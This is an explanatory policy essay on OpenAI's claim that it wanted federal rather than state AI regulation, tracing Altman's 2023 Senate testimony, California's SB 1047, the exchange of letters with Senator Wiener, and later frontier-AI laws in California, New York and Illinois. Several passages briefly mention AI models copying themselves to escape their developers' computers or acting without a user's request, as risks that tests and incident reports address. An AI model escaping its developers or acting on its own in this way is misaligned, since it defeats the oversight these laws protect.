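# Developers' reply that their calls for AI regulation meant federal rules, not state laws

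## What had AI developers asked for, and what did California propose?

In 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which dealt with the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Several frontier developers, the companies that train such models, opposed the bill, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Critics saw a contradiction, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked for AI regulation in testimony to the US Senate a year earlier. OpenAI replied that it had meant federal rules, and that a "patchwork" of differing state laws, all binding on the same company, was the wrong way to regulate AI. Critics rejected this reply because Congress was not passing any such rules, so opposing state laws in the meantime meant opposing regulation in practice. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but the argument continued.

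### What Altman and IBM asked the Senate for

Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on May 16, 2023. He opened by calling "regulatory intervention by governments" critical to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful models, according to the committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). As an example, he said "the U.S. Government" might combine licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability.

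Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman first proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licenses. Second, he wanted safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Third, he wanted independent audits, "not just from the company or the agency", by experts who could say whether a model met the standards.

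Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a license, and asked whether AI tools should need one too, according to *Transcript*, a rush transcript of the hearing (Hendrix, 2023). "We've been calling for this," Altman answered. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law should define what it covers, Altman said the easiest definition would use the amount of computing power that goes into a model. He would have preferred one based on what a model can do, such as help someone create a new biological agent, but he thought that would be harder to write. He also wanted the burden to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading developers, and to spare startups and open-source projects.

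Altman wanted licenses for later models on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities, and not for the models of 2023. Altman (2023) took the same position in *Questions for the Record*, his written answers that June to senators' follow-up questions. He supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models, but added that how to define those models was still an open question.

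Everything concrete in Altman's testimony points to federal or global regulation, and he proposed no role for the states. He named the US government, agreed with senators who had federal agencies in mind, and said that America should "do things first" but that effective rules would have to be global, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) described his proposal as "a U.S. or global agency".

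Altman did not ask Congress to bar states from regulating AI, either, though the subject came up twice in front of him. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychology professor and a critic of the industry, warned that if Missouri and California had different rules, companies might have to train a separate expensive model for each. Altman spoke next and said he wanted to "echo support" for Marcus, but then argued for global standards. Later, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Congress had never passed a privacy law that overrides state law. Her questions to Altman were about songwriters, and he did not respond to the remark. This is weak evidence of his view on state law, because witnesses before Congress talk about what Congress can do, and no senator asked him whether a state should act if Congress did not.

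IBM, the other company testifying, made a different request. Its chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, urged Congress to adopt "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the risk was greatest, rather than regulation of the technology itself. She saw no need for a new agency when Graham pressed her, and conceded only that some tools might "potentially" need a license. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman and other technology leaders welcomed some form of oversight but cautioned against heavy-handed rules. Developers had therefore made at least two different requests for regulation. A company that shared IBM's view could have opposed a bill regulating the models themselves solely because of its content, without raising the question of federal versus state law.

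Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois could not recall large corporations ever coming before the committee to "plead with us to regulate them". Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who chaired the hearing, thought the witnesses' willingness to be regulated was genuine, but he had often met others who said "we're all in favor of rules, but not those rules" and turned out to dislike every rule proposed.

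### Senate Bill 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to very few companies. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) if that computing power would have cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered companies that trained such a model further, if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

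The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". The main cases were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered equivalent harm from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would have been a serious crime. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

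Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that included its testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown, and publish it with only limited redactions. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

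Starting in 2026, the developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The developer had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a model acting on its own without a user's request, to the state attorney general within 72 hours. It could not stop employees from taking concerns about compliance or critical risks to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, or punish them for doing so.

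The attorney general would enforce the bill by suing for damages, court orders and civil penalties. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, courts would consider the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how both compared with its competitors' practice.

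Much of SB 1047 resembles what Altman had described to the Senate, including a computing threshold that leaves startups alone, tests before release and outside audits. The largest difference is that the bill required no license. No California official would have approved a model in advance, and developers would have written their own tests. This made the bill milder than Altman's plan, under which an agency could have barred a company from frontier AI work. The bill was stricter in other ways, since duties began before training and a failure to take reasonable care could lead to punitive damages. The two partly overlapped on liability. In his written answers to the Senate, Altman said that AI companies, the businesses that build on their models and users should share responsibility, and that the law should consider whether a developer had built reasonable safeguards. He warned that overly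 strict rules would lead companies to restrict what their models could do, and that overly lax ones would let a company benefit at society's expense. The bill's test of reasonable care also depended on a developer's safeguards, but the bill voided any contract by which a developer passed its own liability on to its customers.

The bill also provided that it would not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". It required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the Commerce Department. If the bill's requirements strictly conflicted with a federal contract, the contract would prevail.

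The bill changed considerably in the legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) summarizes the version that a state senate committee heard on April 2, which would have set up a state entity to oversee the development of the models. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between June 5 and August 22. The last gave oversight to a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have to approve the state's regulations under the act. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a tracking page for the bill, dates the first senate vote to May 21 and records 48 votes in favor in the Assembly, the lower house, on August 28. The senate approved the final version the next day.

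The industry was divided over the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), while Elon Musk and Anthropic, another frontier developer, gave it cautious support.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, arguing that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large and expensive models (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that "A California-only approach may well be warranted - especially absent federal action by Congress", provided that it rested on empirical evidence and science. He did not say that the matter belonged to Washington, and his openness to a state law counts against citing the veto as support for OpenAI's position.

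Wiener, like OpenAI, would have supported a federal law, as West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported, but he thought that Congress was historically slow to regulate technology and that the state had a responsibility to lead until Congress acted. After the veto, the Office of Senator Wiener issued a statement criticizing "Congress's continuing paralysis" and pointing out that the companies now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Members of Congress had said similar things to Altman at the 2023 hearing. Durbin said that the Senate was built to slow things down, and Chris Coons of Delaware admitted that Congress had failed to pass a privacy law even though industry had been asking for one.

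### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

American states make their own laws on most subjects, including consumer protection and liability for harm, without needing permission from Congress. A company that operates nationally has to obey federal law and the law of each state where it does business. If a state law conflicts with a valid federal law, the federal law prevails. The displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption, and Congress can specify in a statute how far it extends.

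A federal floor sets a minimum standard that every company must meet and lets states require more. A federal ceiling also sets a national standard but forbids states to go beyond it. A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set time, whether or not a federal rule takes their place.

Suppose one state requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 3 days, a neighboring state has no such rule, and Congress then considers a 15-day deadline.

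| What Congress does | Owed in the state with the 3-day rule | Owed in the state with no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A report within 3 days | No report |
| Sets a floor of 15 days | A report within 3 days | A report within 15 days |
| Sets a ceiling of 15 days | A report within 15 days | A report within 15 days |
| Passes a moratorium and no federal rule | No report until the moratorium ends | No report |

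Under the floor, the company in the first state has two duties, one to the state by day 3 and one to the federal government by day 15. The floor adds protection in the second state and takes none away in the first, but it leaves the patchwork in place, because a third state could still choose 5 or 10 days. Only a ceiling or a moratorium removes the differences between states, and the two have very different results for the public. A ceiling can be strict. If Congress set the national deadline at one day and barred the states from changing it, companies everywhere would face a tighter deadline than the strictest state had set. Under a moratorium with no federal rule behind it, companies would have no duty to either government.

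"We meant federal rules" could therefore mean that developers wanted a federal law alongside whatever the states do, or that they wanted one in place of state laws. The second position can become opposition to state laws even if no federal law passes. Altman's testimony shows that he wanted a federal law, but not whether he wanted it to replace state laws, because he never said what should happen to those laws or what a state should do while Congress was still deciding.

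In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive asked for tests before release, outside audits and an agency able to revoke a developer's license. By August 2024, no federal law required any of these. That month, OpenAI sent Wiener a letter explaining why it opposed his state bill, which required the tests and audits but not a license.

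## What did OpenAI's 2024 letter argue, and did it fit what the company had said before?

OpenAI (2024) explained its opposition to SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener dated August 21, 2024, a week before the state Assembly voted on the bill. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, signed the letter and copied it to Governor Newsom and the members of the Assembly. Fortune (2024) had already noted the apparent inconsistency in July, when it reported "frantic pushback" from AI leaders, including some who had previously called for regulation, while federal efforts to regulate AI were making no progress in an election year.

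Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussions and supported "the intent behind some of [the bill's] provisions", above all the aim that companies should develop and release frontier models safely. But he objected to a state doing the regulating. He argued that AI mattered so much to national security and American competitiveness that the regulation of frontier models had to be "shaped and implemented at the federal level". He also argued that a federal set of policies would do more for innovation than "a patchwork of state laws".

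### Kwon's claims and Wiener's answers

Senator Scott Wiener's office published his reply, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), the same day. Wiener began by saying that Kwon's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". He took this to mean that OpenAI considered the bill's core duties "reasonable and implementable": testing a very powerful model for foreseeable risks before releasing it, and being able to shut it down.

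Wiener's claim is a little too strong. Kwon did object to the provisions that gave enforcement to the state attorney general and created a Board of Frontier Models, and a company's silence about a duty doesn't mean it accepts the duty. But Wiener was right on the main point, because Kwon did not object to the tests, the shutdown requirement, the outside audits or the size of the penalties. A developer can ask for regulation and then oppose a badly drafted bill without contradicting itself, but Kwon hardly used that defense, even though the bill could still be changed. Wiener had recently amended it in response to the industry's criticism, though he did not concede every point, according to a second article by Fortune (2024). OpenAI's case therefore rested almost entirely on the claim that the rules should be federal.

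Kwon's longest argument for that claim concerned national security. SB 1047 dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and he wrote that such risks were "best managed by the federal government". He named the White House science office, the Commerce Department's standards institute and its AI Safety Institute, the National Security Council, and the defense and intelligence agencies, and argued that they had the knowledge to manage a crisis and could deal with its international side. He also argued that how open American developers should be with their models depended partly on export controls and investment rules, which he thought federal authorities were best placed to manage.

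Wiener replied that making companies test their models for the ability to cause catastrophe "can only strengthen our national security". He had endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs. Shanahan said the bill "picks up where the White House Executive Order on AI left off". The endorsements are decent evidence that two people who had worked on national defense thought a state law on this subject would not interfere with it. They do not address Kwon's narrower point that a state attorney general or a state board may lack the expertise to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

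Wiener also did not answer Kwon's related warning that states would compete with the federal government for a small pool of experts. Kwon said this would "dilute the already limited expertise across agencies" and leave policy against catastrophic risks weaker and more fragmented.

The two men disagreed most directly over whether companies would leave California. Kwon quoted Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and the ranking member of the House science committee, who saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". He also cited Nancy Pelosi and other members of the state's congressional delegation, who had urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Kwon himself predicted that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state.

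Wiener called this a "tired argument". The bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, so a developer could not escape it by moving to Texas. He added that the technology industry had made the same prediction about California's data privacy law, and that companies had not left. This answers the threat to incorporate elsewhere well, but it is weaker against Lofgren's other possibility, because a company could still avoid the bill by giving up its customers in California. If the bill's duties were heavy enough to slow innovation, as Kwon feared, a federal law with the same duties would slow it in every state. His objection was therefore to what the bill required, and he never said which requirement he had in mind.

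Kwon argued that the federal government was already working on AI. He cited President Biden's executive order on AI, the voluntary safety commitments that OpenAI and other developers had made to the White House in July 2023, and several international agreements. He also named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. One would have given the US AI Safety Institute congressional backing, another concerned access to research resources, and the third concerned AI education.

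Wiener agreed that "ideally Congress would handle this", but pointed out that it had not, and he doubted that it would. California had passed a data privacy law while Congress had not, and if the state had followed OpenAI's reasoning, he said, Californians would have "no protection whatsoever for their data". The privacy example was especially relevant to OpenAI because Altman had supported a national privacy law at the 2023 hearing. When Senator Ossoff asked him whether the country needed one, he said "I think it'd be good", as the Senate Judiciary Committee recorded. Fifteen months later, Congress had still not passed one, and Californians still relied on the state law.

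Kwon closed by arguing that AI was a change on the scale of the telephone or the internet, and that because the federal government is the main regulator of both, AI "needs to be regulated in the same way". Wiener did not address this comparison, but his privacy example is relevant because California's privacy law regulates internet companies where Congress had left a gap.

OpenAI accepted some state regulation of AI in 2024. Kwon wrote that states could pass "targeted AI policies" on matters such as bias in hiring and deepfakes, and that OpenAI was ready to work with state lawmakers on laws of this kind. He also said states could help to build data centers and power plants. He objected to state regulation of frontier models, rather than to a patchwork of state laws in itself. Fifty different laws on deepfakes would also be a patchwork for a company with users in every state, and he raised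 no objection to them.

### The former employees' letter

The day after Kwon's letter, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. Both had resigned from OpenAI, where Saunders had worked on the technical staff and Kokotajlo on the policy staff. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) said they were "disappointed but not surprised" by the company's lobbying. They wrote that Altman had often asked for AI to be regulated, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it".

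They then answered Kwon's main claims. They said the federal measures he had cited were "woefully inadequate" because none of them protected whistleblowers or stopped a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They saw no point in waiting for Congress, which they said had made clear that it would not pass meaningful AI regulation. (Their link for this went to a Punchbowl News article about Steve Scalise, then the House majority leader, who could speak for his party's leadership in the House but not for Congress as a whole.) They also quoted Anthropic's worry that congressional action "will not occur in the necessary window of time".

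They also argued that developers, including OpenAI, had "already largely agreed" to the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. The bill would add a duty for developers to show the public that they were keeping those commitments, and consequences if they were not. Wiener had said much the same, and Kwon's letter gives the argument some support, since he praised the White House commitments for reinforcing OpenAI's existing practices. If the company was already doing most of what the bill required, the burden it objected to must have come from enforcement, or from having a state as the enforcer.

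Saunders and Kokotajlo compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. Anthropic had raised specific concerns and asked for changes, some of which the two disagreed with. It then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance and "presents a feasible compliance burden". They wrote that OpenAI had instead chosen to "fearmonger and offer excuses".

In a brief response, an OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill*. The article then quoted Kwon's sentence about a patchwork of state laws as the company's argument. The complaint is partly fair, because the former employees' line about Altman opposing "actual regulation" leaves out that OpenAI said it wanted federal regulation. But the rest of their letter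 discusses the federal argument at some length. They understood OpenAI's position and thought it was an excuse. Restating it did not answer their objection that Congress was not going to act.

### Three positions that "we meant federal rules" can cover

The dispute is hard to settle as long as "we meant federal rules" stands for one position. It can stand for at least three:

1. Preference: federal rules for frontier models would be better than state rules.
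2. Exclusivity: in the long run, the rules for frontier models should be federal only.
3. No stopgap: states should not regulate frontier models even while there are no federal rules.

Preference alone gives no reason to oppose a state bill, and Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, held that position himself. Exclusivity is stronger, but it still leaves room for a temporary state law that lapses or gives way when Congress acts. Saunders and Kokotajlo had this arrangement in mind when they wrote that if Congress ever did pass a law, "it can preempt CA legislation". The bill's text also gave way to federal law wherever federal law preempted it. Only the third position requires rejecting a state law simply because it is a state law, even when there is no federal law to take its place.

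Altman's statements in 2023 clearly support preference, since he asked for a federal agency, with global standards to follow. He also said a few things that lean toward exclusivity. In his written answers to senators, he said that OpenAI would "strongly support efforts to harmonize the emergent accountability expectations for AI", which sounds like an early version of the complaint about a patchwork. But his examples were the federal standards institute's guidance on AI risk, a trade council between the United States and the European Union, and other global initiatives, none of which involved overriding a state. In the same answers, he expected any new AI law to join "a complex legal and policy landscape" of existing laws, which officials in fields like medicine, education and employment were already adapting to AI, and he did not object to the complexity. In his prepared testimony, *Testimony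 before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) called it "essential to develop regulations that incentivize AI safety", without specifying a level of government.

The most useful evidence on the third position is that Altman proposed self-regulation for the period before new laws took effect. He wrote that companies could make voluntary commitments on testing before release, marking where content came from, and trust and safety. At the hearing he said that companies "have their own responsibility here, no matter what Congress does". Kwon's letter similarly presents the White House commitments as progress. But offering voluntary commitments while a law is pending is very different from opposing a binding state law, and Altman never said at the hearing that he would oppose one.

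Kwon came close to stating exclusivity outright, at least for frontier models, when he wrote that their regulation must take shape at the federal level. He did not state the third position, but his conclusion depends on it or on something very close to it. There was no federal law, so the legislature was choosing between a state law and no law, and Kwon asked it to choose no law.

Kwon could also have reached that conclusion by showing that SB 1047 in particular would do more harm than a few years without rules. His warnings about scarce experts and departing engineers offer some support for that argument, but they apply to nearly any state law on frontier models with real enforcement. He offered no amendment that would have made the bill acceptable, and it is difficult to imagine one that would have satisfied his main objection, which was that a state rather than the federal government would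 be setting the rules. On frontier models, though not on hiring or deepfakes, the letter therefore amounted to the third position, whether or not Kwon would have put it that way.

The letter therefore does not contradict the 2023 testimony. Kwon correctly wrote that OpenAI had "been clear about our support for federal regulation". But he also rejected state rules for frontier models until federal ones existed, a position that was not in the testimony and was the part SB 1047's supporters cared about. A listener in 2023 could reasonably have thought that OpenAI would welcome a law requiring tests and audits, whether Congress or a state passed it first.

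Saunders and Kokotajlo quoted an older remark by Altman that OpenAI would "obviously" comply with and "aggressively support all regulation", and linked to the complaint in Elon Musk's lawsuit against him. Taken literally, "all regulation" would include California's, and the letter would contradict the remark. But they gave no context for it, and few people who say such a thing are promising to back every bill in every legislature, so the remark is better evidence of the impression Altman gave than of a broken commitment.

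A more telling change between 2023 and 2024 is in what OpenAI asked of the federal government. In front of the Senate, Altman had named specific federal duties: licenses from a federal agency, tests before release and independent audits. Kwon's letter asked for "a clear federal framework" but named no duty that it should place on developers, and the word "license" does not appear. If OpenAI's only disagreement with Wiener was about which government should act, the letter was a natural place to repeat what it wanted from the federal one. But a short letter opposing a state bill need not cover everything, and the omission does not prove that OpenAI had dropped the idea of licensing.

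When OpenAI published a later letter to Newsom about harmonizing state and federal rules, it wrote that it "has consistently argued that consistent federal guidelines are the best way" to encourage innovation and stay ahead of China. This is a fair description of OpenAI's preference, but calling federal guidelines "the best way" does not imply that state laws are unacceptable. "Guidelines" is also a much weaker word than any Altman used when Senator Kennedy asked him for specific reforms.

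### Motive and effect

Saunders and Kokotajlo made two charges in the same list, and the evidence for one does little to support the other. They said that OpenAI's complaints "don't seem in good faith", which is a charge that the company either did not believe its own argument or used it to avoid rules it disliked for other reasons. They also said that the country could not wait for Congress. This charge of inaction concerns what happens when a developer opposes a state law and no federal law exists, whatever the developer believes.

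They relied heavily on OpenAI's past conduct to argue that it was insincere. They wrote that the company had pressed departing employees to sign away their right to criticize it or lose millions of dollars in equity, had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures, and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. These serious accusations are good reasons to want the legal protection for whistleblowers that SB 1047 would have provided. But they are weak evidence about whether Kwon believed that frontier models should be regulated by federal law, since a company that mistreats its staff can still sincerely hold that view.

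Their point about Europe is more relevant. They wrote that OpenAI had made the same threat to leave over the European Union's AI Act and then had not left. They linked to a Reuters report from late May 2023, only nine days after Altman appeared in the Senate. The European law would apply across the whole union, which is roughly what Kwon wanted for the United States. This suggests that OpenAI's objections to regulation were sometimes about the rules themselves rather than about states making them. It doesn't prove that OpenAI was insincere, because a company can want regulation in general and honestly think that one version of it is unworkable.

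There is also evidence that OpenAI's preference for federal rules was sincere. Altman asked for a federal agency in May 2023, about nine months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so OpenAI did not invent the preference to defeat the bill. Lofgren and Pelosi, who did not run AI companies, also opposed it. Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about the dangers of AI was "very apparent" to someone sitting beside him, though a person can fear a technology and still want to avoid a particular regulator. The public record of 2024 does not settle what Kwon or Altman privately believed. Internal documents might, as might the company's response to a proposal for a demanding federal law.

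The inaction charge does not depend on whether OpenAI was sincere, since the company was urging the legislature to reject SB 1047 either way. In his reply, Wiener never accused OpenAI of lying. He even called himself "extremely appreciative" that the company seemed to find the bill's core provisions reasonable, though he was probably teasing. He argued that Congress had not acted and probably would not, so leaving the matter to Congress meant leaving the public without protection.

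Whether he was right depends on Congress, not OpenAI. If Congress had passed a strong law within a year or so, opposing SB 1047 would have done the public little harm, because the bill's first audits were not due until 2026. The longer Congress took, the more harm the opposition would have done, because developers would have gone on without the binding duties that California had been ready to impose.

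The effect of the letter is harder to judge than the effect of OpenAI's position. The Assembly passed the bill a week after receiving the letter, so Kwon did not persuade the people he had copied in. Newsom did veto the bill, but it would be unfair to blame that on one company's letter, because he had also heard from Google, Meta and several members of Congress, and the reasons he gave were not OpenAI's.

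Kwon wrote in the letter that "we must continue to work toward effective federal policies", but he set no deadline for Congress. He also did not say whether OpenAI would accept a state law on frontier models if Congress failed to act.

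## Are state laws the wrong vehicle for frontier AI rules?

Kwon's argument for federal rules could be right regardless of why OpenAI made it. He was writing about a bill that never became law. Three states have since passed laws on frontier models, however, and their texts show fairly well where his argument holds and where it fails.

Newsom signed California's SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the earlier bill. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act the same year and amended it before it took effect. Illinois was the third state, and its SB 315 passed almost unanimously in May 2026, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence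 developers*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

### Expertise and classified information

OpenAI was still making Kwon's point about expertise two years after his letter. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should not carry out "highly technical reviews" better suited to federal experts, because those experts have "access to classified systems". He also did not want states "making national security decisions on behalf of the whole country".

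This argument is strong when applied to testing. An examiner judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon has to know which steps are hard, and the federal government keeps much of that knowledge secret. Kwon's warning about scarce experts applies too.

But none of the three laws requires a state to test models. They require large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, and to report serious incidents. A state lawyer can tell without a security clearance that a company published nothing or missed a deadline. All three laws let developers redact published documents to protect national security, and let the state share incident reports with other governments.

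The argument still has some force. Under all three laws, large developers send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. In New York, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services will read these summaries and may struggle to tell which ones are worrying. A state attorney general can also sue a company for breaking its own framework, and such a case might depend on whether the company ran a biological test properly. Illinois partly addresses this problem by requiring a yearly audit from an outside firm with technical expertise in frontier models.

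Federal expertise is a good reason for federal agencies to do the testing, but a poor one for stopping states from requiring disclosure in the meantime, since federal testing and state disclosure rules can operate side by side. Lehane accepted this in the same article, which welcomed state laws on disclosure, incident reports and audits.

### One state deciding for the country

In *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*, a 2025 opinion article for Bloomberg Government, law professor Oliver Roberts warned that California's rules "could effectively dictate AI policy for the rest of the country". The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) made the same complaint about state regulation generally, arguing that states that copy California "impose their preferences on the national economy".

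Developers are right that one state's law can have effects beyond that state. A developer is unlikely to run one safety process for Californians and another for everyone else, so a California rule about how companies manage catastrophic risk will apply in practice to a model used in Ohio, where nobody voted for the legislators who wrote the rule.

States also have skewed incentives, because preventing a catastrophe benefits the whole country while the economic cost of regulating developers falls mostly on the places where they have offices and staff. California might therefore regulate too little, to protect a local industry, while a state with no AI companies might regulate too much, because the cost would fall elsewhere. Congress represents both the people who would benefit and those who would bear the cost. This seems to me the main advantage of a federal law, and it would remain even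 if state regulators had enough expertise.

The objection is much weaker against a temporary state law, though. If no government acts, the developers decide how to manage these risks, and the voter in Ohio has no say over the developers either. Congress can also preempt SB 53 whenever it has the votes.

California and Illinois have accepted the case for uniformity within their own borders. California's SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk if they were adopted in 2025 or later, and Illinois's SB 315 makes regulating frontier models an exclusive power of the state. Both acts also set statewide rules. A federal ceiling would likewise limit the states' power while setting a national rule, but a moratorium would limit it without setting one.

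By July 2026 OpenAI could hardly make this objection in full. Lehane wrote that, without a federal law, states could "create a de facto national standard" by passing laws that mirror one another. Under that plan, a few large states would set policy for the country.

### When do differing laws cost more?

Even people who defend state laws dislike a patchwork of them. More than 30 California legislators from both parties, including Wiener, wrote to Congress to oppose a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation*. They also recognized "the undesirability of a 'patchwork'" and asked for targeted federal rules.

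The burden of a patchwork of state laws depends on how the laws differ. If one state requires an incident report within 15 days and another requires it within 72 hours, a company can comply with both by reporting within 72 hours everywhere. If one state requires companies to publish their test results and another forbids it, no single practice satisfies both laws, so a company has to treat the two states differently or leave one of them. If two states require the same facts by the same date but on different forms, a company has to fill in both, which wastes some staff time but doesn't change how it builds or tests its models.

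The table compares the texts of three laws: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | How they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Same | Same | No difference |
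| Developers with the full set of duties | More than $500 million in revenue the year before | Same | Same | No difference |
| Published safety framework | Yes, on ten listed topics | Yes, on the same topics, but "in detail" | Yes, on the same topics, from 2028 | Nested |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Nested |
| Recipient of the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Form only |
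| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 | Nested |
| Filing on ownership and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year from 2027 | Nested in timing, otherwise form only |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | Penalties can add up |

The requirements in the table do not conflict. The three laws define a "critical safety incident" in nearly the same words, and all shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer that learns of an ordinary reportable incident on Monday morning can meet every deadline by writing one report and sending it to the three states by Thursday morning, which takes little extra work. The ownership filings are more burdensome because New York and Illinois require almost identical information on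 different schedules, and each charges large developers a share of its program's running costs.

The laws avoid some conflicts because each lets a developer black out parts of a published document to comply with another federal or state law. If one state protected a fact that another required the developer to publish, the developer could often leave it out.

The largest difference among the three states' laws is Illinois's audit requirement. Each year, an auditor with no financial stake in the developer must check whether it has complied with the law's requirements on its framework and disclosures, and must describe any material departures. The developer must then publish the report with suitable redactions. Because California and New York require no audit, a company that pays for the Illinois one has satisfied all three states on this point. The audit is still a real expense that two of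 the three legislatures chose not to impose, but developers don't have to pay for duplicate audits. Objections to the requirement are therefore objections to the audit itself or to Illinois setting the level for the country, and neither has much to do with inconsistent laws.

Penalties don't fit any of the three kinds of difference because they are not requirements, but they can add up. If a developer broke its own framework and all three states sued, it could owe $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a repeat. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that could face these penalties, $7 million is 1.4 percent of a year's revenue.

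Lawyers have described the three state laws in opposite terms. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, wrote that SB 315 "adds to an emerging patchwork". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) called the result "essentially a national framework", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found "the same core regulatory template" in all three states. The statutes fit the description of a national framework much better than that of a patchwork, at least for now.

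The state laws could still diverge. New York's office may consider requiring additional reports and publications. California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. If the legislature adopted its recommended changes, the same company might count as large in one state but not in another. The states have also prepared differently for a federal law. California and New York may let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of their own. Illinois would accept federal compliance for its whole act, but only if the federal rule also required audits as strict as those in Illinois. If Congress set minimum standards without audits, developers would still need an audit under Illinois law.

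### How many state laws are there, and what do they cost?

In a March 2025 filing, OpenAI asked for relief from "781 and counting" state AI-related bills, which Roberts took to mean that companies might face "50 different AI safety standards". But most bills fail. Introl's *Federal vs. State AI Law Showdown* counts more than 700 state AI bills and 45 enacted laws in 2024, a rate of roughly 6 percent. At that rate, 781 bills would produce about 50 laws, though Introl is a technology vendor, not a legislative research service, so its totals are only a rough guide.

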